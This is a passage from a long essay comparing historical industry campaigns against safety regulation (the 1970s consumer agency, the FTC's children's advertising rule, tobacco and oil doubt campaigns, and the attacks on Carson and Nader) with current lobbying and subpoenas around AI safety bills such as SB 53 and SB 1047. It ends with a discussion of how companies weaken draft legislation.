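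Business organisations grew quickly. The National Association of Manufacturers moved to Washington in 1975, registered as a lobbying organisation for the first time, and nearly merged with its old rival, the US Chamber of Commerce. In 1977 the Chamber founded a litigation centre to challenge regulations in court, copying a method that Ralph Nader's lawyers had used against business. Forty companies put up $1 million to fight a single OSHA proposal on cancer-causing substances, and their group later grew to more than 150 companies and trade associations.

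Time's *The Swarming Lobbyists*, from the late 1970s, reported that more than 500 corporations had Washington lobbies, up from 100 ten years earlier. Ford Motor Company had gone from three representatives in the early 1960s to a staff of 40. According to Buchsbaum's *Minding Everybody's Business*, business political action committees, which collect donations for candidates, raised over $50 million in 1978, up from less than $10 million in 1976. Their fundraising could still grow much further, because two-thirds of the 500 largest industrial companies had no such committee, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Corporate Money Stalks Capitol Hill*.

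Some of this growth had causes other than Nader. New campaign finance laws had limited individual donations to $1,000 and made it easier for companies to set up committees. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributed the growth in lobbying to the growth of government, since federal spending had quadrupled in about a decade. The number of state governments with offices in Washington rose from five in 1970 to 34 about ten years later, which consumer laws can hardly explain. Companies were also fighting trade unions, and one of the Roundtable's early successes was helping to stop a bill that would have let workers picket in support of strikers at other firms.

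The companies' arguments changed along with their organisations, partly because of a 1974 federal appeals court ruling on OSHA's asbestos standard. The court held that a safety rule could lawfully put individual companies out of business, and counted as economically infeasible only if it threatened a whole industry. According to *Liberalism at Work*, trade associations then put less weight on their own members' costs and more on lost productivity, inflation and foreign competition. In 1979 the Roundtable published a study estimating that six regulatory agencies had cost 48 of its member companies $2.6 billion in 1977, more than a tenth of what those companies spent on plant and equipment. The estimate did not account for the benefits of the rules.

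### The consumer agency

Nader and his allies wanted Congress to create a small federal office to represent consumers when other agencies made decisions. Its lawyers and economists could have argued for lower utility rates or safer food, but the final version of the proposal would have given the office no regulatory authority, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

The idea was popular in Congress at first. The Senate passed a version by 74 votes to 4 in 1970, according to a bill summary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Support fell over three later votes in the House.

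| Congress | House vote | Share in favour | President's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–72 | 344–44 | 89% | Nixon accepted the House version |
| 1975–76 | 208–199 | 51% | Ford threatened a veto |
| 1977–78 | 189–227 | 45% | Carter supported the bill |

Companies fought the proposal well before they had the votes to defeat it in the House. In 1972 its Senate supporters failed three times to end a filibuster. Nader's column *Nixon and Big Business Block Consumer Bills* (1972) describes White House aides running that filibuster with the Grocery Manufacturers of America and a Procter & Gamble executive who had worked for Nixon.

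Jimmy Carter's election removed the threat of a veto, and the consumer agency bill seemed sure to pass. *A Carter Issue Turns on Him* (Johnson, 1978) reports that one trade association's Washington representative privately told clients to prepare to live with the new agency. But Carter told a meeting of consumer groups that Congress had been more inclined to support the bill when a president had promised to veto it (Carter, 1977, *Consumer Agency Legislation*). Part of the reason is probably that members could then please consumer groups by voting for a bill they knew would not become law. Business probably also lobbied harder once the bill had a real chance, as the fixed-cost model predicts.

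Mark Green, who ran Nader's lobbying group Congress Watch, described the campaign against the bill in a Washington Post article, reprinted in Clean Up City of St. Augustine's *1978 Agency for Consumer Protection* (2022). The Roundtable hired Leon Jaworski, the former Watergate prosecutor, to lobby. It also paid a syndicate to send ready-made editorials and cartoons to 3,800 newspapers, which printed them about 2,000 times without any sign that a business lobby was behind them. The Chamber publicised a poll in which 81 per cent of Americans opposed a new consumer agency. Respondents had been asked about an additional agency "on top of all the other agencies", and the Library of Congress judged the poll biased. The pollster Louis Harris asked a more neutral question and found 55 per cent in favour and 28 per cent against.

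Tip O'Neill, the Speaker of the House, said he had never seen such extensive lobbying in 25 years. The House rejected the bill on 8 February 1978.

It is unclear how much the lobbying contributed to the defeat. The National Association of Manufacturers told its members that business deserved "all the credit", and Nader and Green also blamed business money. But the association had reason to impress its members, and Nader's side had reason to excuse its defeat, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Johnson lists other causes that people gave at the time: Carter was busy with the Panama Canal treaties and energy, his congressional staff were inept or half-hearted, and Nader had needlessly antagonised members of Congress. Most of the fall in House support also came before Carter took office, although the two votes aren't strictly comparable because the 1971 vote was on a version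 that the White House had found acceptable.

The timing of the vote may also have mattered. House leaders had planned to hold it in November 1977 but withdrew the bill because they thought it would lose. Green names ten members who said in November that they would support the bill but did not in February, and two other supporters who had left Congress by then. Even if all ten voted no in February, winning back all twelve votes would have cut the margin of defeat from 38 to 16. But some members voted no only once the bill was clearly lost, and on the morning of the February vote the business lobbyists expected to win by only eight.

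The lobby's most effective tactic was to give members a reason to fear voting yes. Several told Green that they liked the bill but did not want to explain "500 times" at home why it was not just more government. The complaint was persuasive because many voters distrusted Washington, and Carter himself had campaigned against bureaucracy. Some opponents clearly meant it. Congressman Nick Rahall of West Virginia said in a 1978 press release from his office that existing agencies ought to be doing the job already. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the industry's intent is beyond doubt and its influence is likely. The harm is harder to show, because nobody knows how much good a small office with no powers would have done.

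### The national nanny

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In 1977 Carter appointed as its chairman Michael Pertschuk, who had spent 14 years on the staff of the Senate committee that oversaw the agency. In early 1978, after petitions from three consumer groups, the FTC proposed rules on television advertising to children. Westen (2006), who was in charge of developing the proposals, recalls the main ones in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. The FTC would ban all advertising to children too young to understand what an advertisement is. For older children, it would ban advertisements for the sugary foods most harmful to teeth and make companies selling other sugary products pay for health messages.

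Pertschuk had concluded that few members of Congress would side with junk food against children. In a later lecture, *Stoning the National Nanny*, Pertschuk (1981) described how wrong this was. On 1 March 1978 the Washington Post, usually an ally, called the plan "a preposterous intervention" that would make the agency "a great national nanny". Pertschuk's opponents could now say they were the ones defending the family, since it was the parents' job to decide what children watch and eat.

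The affected industries raised $16 million to fight the proposal, equal to a quarter of the FTC's budget. One lobbyist coordinated 32 companies and associations. Westen believes the agency caused much of this opposition by putting every remedy into one proceeding, which united makers of cereal, sweets, sugar and toys with broadcasters and wheat farmers. Even cigarette companies, which did not advertise to children on television, joined because they thought they would be next.

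The proposal was also hard to write as a workable rule. FTC staff found only one programme, *Captain Kangaroo*, whose audience was half young children. To cover Saturday morning television, they would have had to include any programme whose audience was about 19 per cent young children, and so ban advertisements seen mostly by older children and adults. They also could not sensibly define which foods to restrict, because dried fruit and potato crisps turned out to be among the worst for teeth.

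Other industries with complaints against the FTC then joined in. They included used-car dealers, life insurers, the citrus cooperative Sunkist and funeral directors, whom the agency wanted to make publish itemised prices. A Chamber spokesman called them all "Victims of the FTC". By late 1979 the House had voted by about two to one to stop the funeral rule. Wendell Ford, the senator leading the negotiations on the final bill, planned to accept every industry's amendment so that the amendments' supporters would together have enough votes to override a presidential veto.

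That plan failed because the FTC's supporters also organised. Unions, consumer groups and associations of the elderly formed a coalition, nearly a hundred newspapers published editorials defending the agency, and the television programme *60 Minutes* showed members of Congress championing one industry after another. Carter promised to veto any bill that would cripple the FTC. In April 1980 he told the negotiators which provisions he would refuse, and they gave way. Soon afterwards the agency closed briefly because Congress had let its funding lapse.

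The FTC Improvements Act of 1980 barred the agency from restricting children's advertising as unfair, which left only deception as a basis for a rule. It also allowed Congress to veto future FTC rules by a vote of both houses, a power the courts later struck down. The FTC could study the insurance industry only if a congressional committee asked it to. But the funeral rule and the case against Sunkist could go ahead.

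The FTC dropped its proposal on children's advertising in 1981. Its staff still thought that young children could not understand advertising, but they had found no workable remedy, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of capture. The agency's later caution is better evidence. Pertschuk notes that the FTC found cigarette warnings grossly inadequate but hesitated to propose a rule requiring new ones, and that it had not asked Congress for permission to resume its insurance studies. He may be biased because he took part in the fight, but he was still a commissioner and knew the agency first-hand.

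### Overreach, recession or an earlier offensive

Beales (2004), who was then head of consumer protection at the FTC, blames the agency in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*. He argues that skilled lobbying alone could not have produced such a response from Congress, and that most people saw the proposal as gross overreach. The Cato Institute's *The Wages of Zealotry* made a similar case in 1980. *Raiding Progress* extends the blame to the whole movement. It argues that business had largely accepted the regulation of the 1930s, which tried to keep each industry healthy, and organised only when Nader's followers treated cooperation between companies and regulators as corruption.

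Overreach explains why the FTC lost the Washington Post's support, but not why companies had been fighting the consumer agency since about 1970, eight years before anyone called the FTC a nanny. Modest proposals also met strong opposition. An office with no power to regulate drew the heaviest lobbying O'Neill had seen, and the House voted to stop a rule that required little more of funeral directors than a price list. A defender of the overreach theory could reply that by then business was too angry to judge each proposal separately. That may be true, but then moderation in any one bill would have offered little protection.

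The political scientist David Vogel put more weight on the economy. In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), he argued that business loses political power when people take prosperity for granted and regains it when they worry about growth. In the late 1960s, Americans assumed that industry could afford to be cleaner and safer. After the oil shocks, inflation and recessions of the 1970s, they were more willing to believe that regulation destroyed jobs. Ron-El's *Mobilizing Consumers* (2022) likewise attributes the consumer movement's decline to both repeated economic crises and renewed business lobbying. Falling profits also made it harder for many manufacturers to absorb the cost of new rules.

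This theory is good at explaining why business began to win but less good at explaining why it organised, since Powell wrote his memorandum and executives founded the Roundtable before the first oil shock in 1973.

*Environmentalism Contained* (Conley, 2006) uses internal company documents to show that several industries were on the offensive against the environmental movement by the early 1970s, and some before that. This contradicts the usual account, in which the movement caught industry off guard and industry recovered only in the late 1970s. Makers of bottles and cans promoted recycling to head off laws requiring refundable deposits. Energy and manufacturing companies pressed for regulators to weigh costs against benefits, and chemical companies demanded ever stronger proof of harm before the government restricted a product.

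If companies were already resisting before the main laws passed, the laws cannot have caused all of the resistance. But the resistance Conley describes was still mostly a response to campaigners, whose demands threatened these companies before Congress acted. The industries most exposed to new rules seem to have fought early and separately. The broad alliance came later, when the laws had given companies in general something to oppose, and it started winning major votes when the economy had made voters and politicians more sympathetic to business. On this evidence, the movement's success probably helped create the business lobby, though inflation, unions and the growth of government would have brought many companies to Washington anyway.

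### What survived

The new lobby was much better at stopping proposals than at repealing laws. The car safety law, the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the workplace safety law all remained in force, and the FTC kept its basic powers. Green cited an estimate that the car safety law alone was saving 12,000 lives a year. A movement that wins such laws may do far more good than harm, even if it provokes a lobby that blocks the next few.

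Opponents did weaken some of these laws in practice. A business-funded legal group helped bring the case in which the Supreme Court barred OSHA from inspecting workplaces without a warrant if the employer objected. Cost-benefit tests and demands for more scientific proof could delay a rule for years. Campaigners could therefore lose some of the protections they had won even when the statute survived.

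The funeral rule survived too, and took effect in 1984. Pertschuk says it survived because the proposal was simple, its elderly supporters were organised, and the rest of business did not care to defend the funeral industry. The Chamber stayed out of it. Lobbyists fighting the children's advertising rule even opposed the funeral directors' amendment in the House, because they feared such an unpopular cause would endanger the whole bill.

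The business alliance did not stay united. Once Ronald Reagan was president, companies had less to oppose and began to disagree about taxes and the deficit. Waterhouse sees more division than unity among them by the 1980s, although the lobbying offices stayed open.

### How far AI resembles this case

Some of the arguments have hardly changed. In 1979 business lobbyists said the FTC was helping Japan, and AI companies now tell lawmakers that regulation would help China. Some investors and startups oppose rules written only for frontier developers because, like the cigarette makers, they fear being next.

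Consumer and environmental campaigners, however, had won strong federal laws before most of business organised, and those laws outlasted the backlash. AI safety campaigners in the United States have won laws in California and New York but nothing comparable from Congress, and their opponents already have lobbyists and a super PAC. A backlash that only blocked new federal rules would therefore harm their cause much more than it harmed Nader's.

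AI companies are also less united than business was in 1978. The Roundtable's members could all oppose the consumer agency because none stood to gain from it, whereas Anthropic funds campaigns for safeguards that OpenAI's president spends money to defeat. Most other companies have little reason to fight a rule that covers only a handful of developers. In that respect frontier developers resemble the funeral directors more than "all business", although they are far richer and many other companies now depend on their products.

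## How industries attack the evidence and the campaigners

A campaign for safety rules needs evidence of harm and campaigners the public trusts. Most lobbyists leave these alone and argue about cost, jobs or foreign competition, as American business groups did in the 1970s. But some threatened industries have also tried to make the evidence look doubtful or the campaigners look dishonest. Legislators who are unsure whether the harm is real, or who distrust the campaigners, have an easy reason to delay, which is often enough for the industry.

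### Tobacco companies and doubt

By the end of 1953 the evidence against cigarettes was strong. In 1950, the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 other hospital patients. Only two of the men with cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the others. Then Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that cigarette tar painted on the backs of mice produced tumours.

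The industry's own scientists found this kind of evidence persuasive. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research in early 1953 and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958, three British tobacco industry scientists toured American laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

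The tobacco companies said something different in public. Their heads met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they said that the authorities did not agree on what caused lung cancer, and promised money for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

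The research body that the cigarette companies founded spent hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades. Much of the work was sound, but it covered topics such as heredity and how cells become malignant, which could not settle whether cigarettes were to blame. When other researchers surveyed the scientists it funded, most said that smoking causes lung cancer. The companies only needed to be able to say that research was continuing, so nobody had to falsify a result.

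Internal documents that later came out through lawsuits and leaks show that the tobacco industry deliberately cast doubt on the evidence that smoking is harmful. A 1969 memorandum from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contains the sentence "Doubt is our product". In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described its strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

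The industry also tried to raise the standard of proof, most openly in the dispute over second-hand smoke. In the early 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that second-hand smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. Philip Morris funded a group called The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition and promoted rules of "good epidemiology" that sounded like ordinary scientific caution but would have set aside any study finding less than a doubling of risk. Living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by roughly a quarter, so no number of studies could have established the harm under those rules.

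In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of second-hand smoke. Of the 39 that found it harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. These ties predicted a review's conclusion, but the review's quality did not.

It is hard to say how much the tobacco companies' tactics delayed regulation. Cigarettes are addictive, and tobacco-growing states had powerful members of Congress, so regulation would have been slow anyway. But the first American warning labels appeared only in 1966, and the law that required them stopped states from requiring stronger ones. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

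Oil companies later did something similar, although most of the harm they disputed was still in the future. Exxon's scientists began modelling global warming in the late 1970s, and Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the scientists' projections had matched later temperatures. In the 1990s an industry group called the Global Climate Coalition argued in public that the science was too uncertain to justify cutting emissions. Yet its technical advisers had written in a 1995 draft that the basis of the greenhouse effect was "well established". In 1998 a team convened by the American Petroleum Institute wrote a plan that defined victory partly as average citizens recognising "uncertainties in climate science". Some of those uncertainties were real, such as how fast the planet would warm, but the industry deceived the public by using them to cast doubt on a mechanism that its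 own experts accepted.

### Rachel Carson and Ralph Nader

In 1962 the biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, which described how DDT and other pesticides were killing wildlife and might be harming people. Before the book appeared, a lawyer for the pesticide maker Velsicol wrote to her publisher suggesting it was inaccurate. The lawyer also warned of "sinister influences" that wanted to cut the West's food supply to the level of the communist countries. The publisher had a toxicologist check the disputed passages, then published the book.

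The industry's trade association reportedly spent $250,000 on its response to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, and Monsanto circulated a parody in which insects overrun a country without pesticides. A spokesman for American Cyanamid said that following Carson would return humanity to the Dark Ages. This misrepresented Carson's position, since she had asked for much more careful use of pesticides, not a ban on all of them.

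The attacks gave the book more publicity. In April 1963 CBS broadcast a television programme in which Carson, calm and already seriously ill, appeared alongside the American Cyanamid spokesman. The following month President Kennedy's science advisers issued a report that largely supported her, but the federal government did not ban most uses of DDT until 1972.

General Motors (GM) went further with Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer. In the first chapter of *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Nader said the rear suspension of GM's Chevrolet Corvair could make the car roll over. GM's lawyers had private detectives investigate him. The detectives told Nader's friends and former teachers that they were checking him for a job, and asked about his politics, his sex life and whether he was anti-Semitic. They also followed him, including into a Senate office building.

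Reporters learned of the surveillance in February 1966, while a Senate subcommittee was holding hearings on car safety. GM said it had only wanted to know whether Nader was working for people suing it over the Corvair. In March its president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a televised subcommittee hearing. Nader's book became a bestseller. Both houses passed the vehicle safety law unanimously that summer. Nader later used a $425,000 settlement from GM to fund more campaigning.

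President Johnson had already asked Congress for a car safety law, so some law would probably have passed even without the scandal, but the scandal made it much harder to defend the car makers' preference for voluntary standards.

GM also had a reasonable defense against Nader's criticism, though it never got much credit for it. Government tests in 1972 found that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars of its time. GM might have won the technical dispute, but by attacking Nader it had made the dispute about its own conduct.

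### When these attacks backfire

GM's attack on Nader came to light within weeks, during hearings where senators could call the company's president to answer for it. The tobacco companies' private views stayed hidden for decades, and by the time internal documents revealed them, the companies had already succeeded in spreading doubt. Those documents then badly damaged the industry in court. An attack on a campaigner is therefore riskiest for a company when it is easy to discover and a legislature is already looking at the issue.

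Such attacks also fail when a body that both sides respect can examine the evidence, as Kennedy's advisers did for Carson. They are also more likely to fail if the target is much smaller than the attacker and has nothing to hide, as when GM's detectives investigated Nader and found nothing they could use.

These famous cases make backfiring look more common than it is. People rarely write about researchers who drop a subject after a lawyer's letter, or small groups that close because they cannot pay their legal bills.

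### "Doomers" and their donors

People who think AI is likely to destroy humanity are sometimes called doomers, but critics of AI safety groups apply the word much more widely. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks was drawing on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture. Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI and traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted fraudster who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt called the movement "top down".

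Open Philanthropy replied that it considered technology a great benefit and that leaders in both parties shared its concerns about AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (the charitable movement many of the donors belong to), said the groups were far less coordinated than Sacks supposed.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that this money had changed public opinion. It found that 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries differ in too many other ways, including press freedom and recent economic growth, for the gap to show what donors achieved. Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the main topics these donors fund groups to discuss.

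A month earlier, Sacks made a different charge against Anthropic. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that he accused its co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". This is an accusation of entrenching capture, and supporting it requires evidence about who gains from particular rules.

Safety groups are an odd choice of main target. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, describes them as the most pro-technology and least left-wing opponents that Sacks and like-minded investors face, and thinks they are targeted partly because of an old quarrel within Silicon Valley. Another possible reason is that calling a bill's supporters "doomers" shifts the debate to human extinction, even when the case for the bill doesn't depend on it. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish safety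 plans and report serious incidents, which a legislator can support without any view on extinction.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, which had three full-time employees and was campaigning for SB 53. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and now a competitor, who wanted to stop it from becoming a conventional for-profit company. In that case, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

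Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's reasons for the subpoenas in October. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon said the brief and Encode's incomplete disclosure of its funding raised fair questions about whether a competitor was behind the group. He called subpoenas a routine part of litigation. He later added that the other groups had also campaigned against the restructuring, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

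Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and that it had never spoken to him. Calvin said the company had used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Kwon then published the nine requests for documents, which *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reprinted with hostile commentary. Most of the requests mention Musk, but one was for the identity of every Encode donor and the amount each gave, another was for everything about OpenAI's governance, and a third was for "all Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Kwon answered that lawyers ask for "all" documents as a starting point and then negotiate.

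OpenAI sent similar subpoenas to other groups. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), Tyler Johnston, the only employee of a watchdog called the Midas Project, said the project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. OpenAI wanted the project to disclose all its funding sources and its communications about the restructuring, which would have exposed former employees who had spoken in confidence. Another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly had to answer a request about the vetoed SB 1047. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

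OpenAI's suspicion had some basis in at least one case, since Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, one of the seven, in 2015. A company may reasonably ask whether a rival that is suing it is also paying its critics. But the request about SB 53 is hard to explain by the lawsuit, because Encode's conversations with legislators had no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI could change its corporate form. According to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, a magistrate judge had let OpenAI look into Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company but began to reconsider after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for, and in late August ruled that this inquiry must wait.

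GM had given almost the same reason for investigating Nader, saying it wanted to know whether the other side in a lawsuit was backing him. But GM acted in secret and looked for damaging information about Nader's private life. OpenAI used an open procedure that a court could supervise, and Encode faced no penalty when it refused to hand over any documents.

The subpoenas still burdened the groups. Encode found lawyers who would work for free. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer declined, at least one of them because of the dispute. Lack of insurance could limit a small watchdog more than the subpoena did.

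OpenAI's reputation suffered too. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company must not become a frightening power. The backlash probably did not help SB 53 pass, because Calvin held back most of the story until the governor had signed the bill, for fear of distracting from it. There is also no sign that the intimidation, if that is what it was, weakened the bill.

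### Which criticisms are fair

It is fair to ask who funds everyone in this debate. Barnes and Bero's result is a good reason to be careful with research whose funder needs a particular answer. Most donors to AI safety groups do not need one, although those with stakes in Anthropic could gain from rules that suit it. A subtler problem is that a donor who funds only people already worried about AI will build a field that leans that way, even if no grant changes anyone's mind. The same is true of investors who fund think tanks that dislike regulation.

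Campaigners should also be open about paid persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety groups have been signing up content creators to spread warnings about the technology. If those creators are paid, viewers ought to know, just as newspaper readers in the 1970s ought to have known that the Business Roundtable had paid for the editorials they were reading. Paid warnings can still be correct, so Encode's arguments, like the Roundtable's, have to be judged on their merits.

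Criticism of the evidence carries more weight. Doll and Hill had patients to count, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so claims about the largest risks rest on forecasts, and experts disagree widely about them. The Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. The tobacco companies' offence was to deny in public what their own scientists told them in private, and asking campaigners for better evidence does not in itself amount to that. Nobody has produced documents showing that an AI developer did the same about catastrophic risk, and several developers' leaders have warned of that risk openly.

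Climate change is a closer parallel to AI risk than tobacco is, because it also began as a forecast. But Exxon's scientists could work from well-understood physics and check their results against a temperature record, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have no equivalent of either yet.

When evidence is weak, people can honestly disagree about whether a rule is worthwhile. Suppose a testing requirement would cost developers $1 billion, and the catastrophe it guards against would cost $1 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point. A campaigner who thinks it would lower the chance by a full point values the rule at $10 billion, while a sceptic who thinks the figure is a hundredth of a point values it at $100 million. No existing study shows which of them is right. It would be a mistake either to demand certainty or to treat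 the sceptic as a denier.

A better way to recognise manufactured doubt is to look at how a company responds to rules that would produce the missing evidence. Incident reports and published test results would help show whether the forecasts are accurate. A company that opposes strict rules because too little is known, and also opposes reporting rules, is doing what the tobacco industry did with its threshold for second-hand smoke.

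Some of the evidence no longer depends on forecasts. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53 after its own cybersecurity incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Such incidents are good evidence that models can hack, but much weaker evidence that they could cause a catastrophe.

### Capture in the news

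In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how common such tactics are. They listed 27 mechanisms, in five categories, that they think enable capture of AI regulation.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Revolving door, officials owning shares |
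| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through industry consortia |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding laws, retaliating against critics |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, playing down harms |

They then read 100 news articles and marked each mechanism they saw. Twenty-five came from a collection of articles about capture that experts had assembled. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Two people read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and none in common for 35, so they discussed their differences and agreed on a final list.

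That list has 249 instances. The most common mechanisms mostly involved framing the debate or evading the law. Nearly half the articles also contained an argument that the researchers thought companies or governments were using to justify capture. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 per cent of articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15 per cent) and appeals to the national interest. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* appeals to the national interest when it warns that Chinese companies would benefit if inconsistent state rules slowed American ones.

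Birhane and colleagues caution that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports, so the frequencies depend heavily on which articles are chosen. Many of the instances would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, has not necessarily changed any policy, and the claim that a rule would stifle innovation is sometimes true. The list is useful for noticing tactics, but the count of 249 instances is weak evidence of how far AI regulation has been captured, and does not by itself support the paper's call to treat capture as an emergency.

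### Who brings evidence to regulators

American agencies must invite written comments from the public before they issue most rules. If AI companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, as some scholars fear, that material should appear in these comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten federal agencies. They excluded more than 10,000 very short comments, mostly from individuals, as well as mass mailings and duplicates. They then used language models to extract every source cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

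Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Comments of the same length from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, perhaps because businesses leave the formal argument to them.

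Tran and colleagues found that businesses did not cite their own work unusually often, contrary to what they had expected from earlier research on the food industry. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through superior information. They also note that companies call for "evidence-based" policy but supply little evidence themselves. Both points are reasonable, but citation counts don't measure whether a source was any good or whether the commenter described it fairly. The researchers call civil society groups "honest brokers" because these groups cite many kinds of source, but a group can do that and still select only sources that support its case.

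The study also could not measure whether any of this evidence influenced the agencies. Many of the proposals have not led to a rule, and companies can also reach officials in ways that don't require anyone to file a list of sources, such as the private dinners that Wei and colleagues heard about.

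## How industry weakens a safety bill while it is being written

Companies that cannot stop a safety bill can still change what it requires by meeting with legislators, writing to committees and seeking late amendments. Changing a few words in a definition can matter more than the bill's stated purpose. California, New York and the European Union have all adopted rules on frontier AI that require less of developers than earlier drafts did. Some of the lost clauses would have protected people and others would not have worked, so each change has to be judged separately.

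### Seven ways to weaken a draft

Suppose a bill covers any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. From next January, the developer must pay outside experts to test the model before release. A developer that breaks the rule can be fined up to 10 per cent of the model's training cost.

| Method | What goes into the draft | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying text | A company's own safety policy, reworded as law | A duty the company already meets |
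| Raising the threshold | 10²⁶ in place of 10²⁵ | Fewer developers have to test |
| Winning an exemption | "Except models that anyone may download" | Some powerful models go untested |
| Replacing a duty with disclosure | "Must publish a description of its tests" | A developer may test very little if it admits this |
| Cutting the penalty | A maximum fine of $1 million | The top fine for a $500 million model falls from $50 million to $1 million |
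| Delaying the start | "In three years" in place of "next January" | Several generations of models escape the rule |
| Shifting the duty | "Any hospital or bank that uses the model must test it" | The developer owes nothing |

Legislators have few technical staff, so a company that offers finished clauses has an advantage. "The 'ethics vs safety' fight misses the real enemy", an opinion piece by a safety advocate in *Transformer*, describes two attempts by companies to influence the wording of European policy. Google reportedly wanted EU recommendations to copy a phrase from its own ethics guidelines, and Meta sent policymakers a 134-page document on how to rewrite the AI Act. A former congressional staffer who spoke to Wei and colleagues thought that large companies sometimes want their existing practices made law because this costs them little and forces competitors to catch up.

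Another of their interviewees described companies trying to move requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. Some duties belong with the deploying business, since a hospital knows its patients better than a developer does. But a hospital cannot retrain the model and has no reason to find out whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

### SB 1047

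Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It aimed to prevent disasters such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage. Its sponsors were Encode (then called Encode Justice), the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, and Economic Security California Action, which was concerned about the market power of large technology companies.

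SB 1047 first relied on a "positive safety determination", according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under the March version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities. If it could not, it had to secure the model against theft, write a safety plan, build in a shutdown mechanism, and test the model after training. It could not train or release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

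A coalition of trade associations called this a catch-22, because nobody can rule out dangers in a model that does not exist yet. The committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill. It said developers only had to decide whether they could rule out such dangers, and that most would decide they couldn't and take the precautions.

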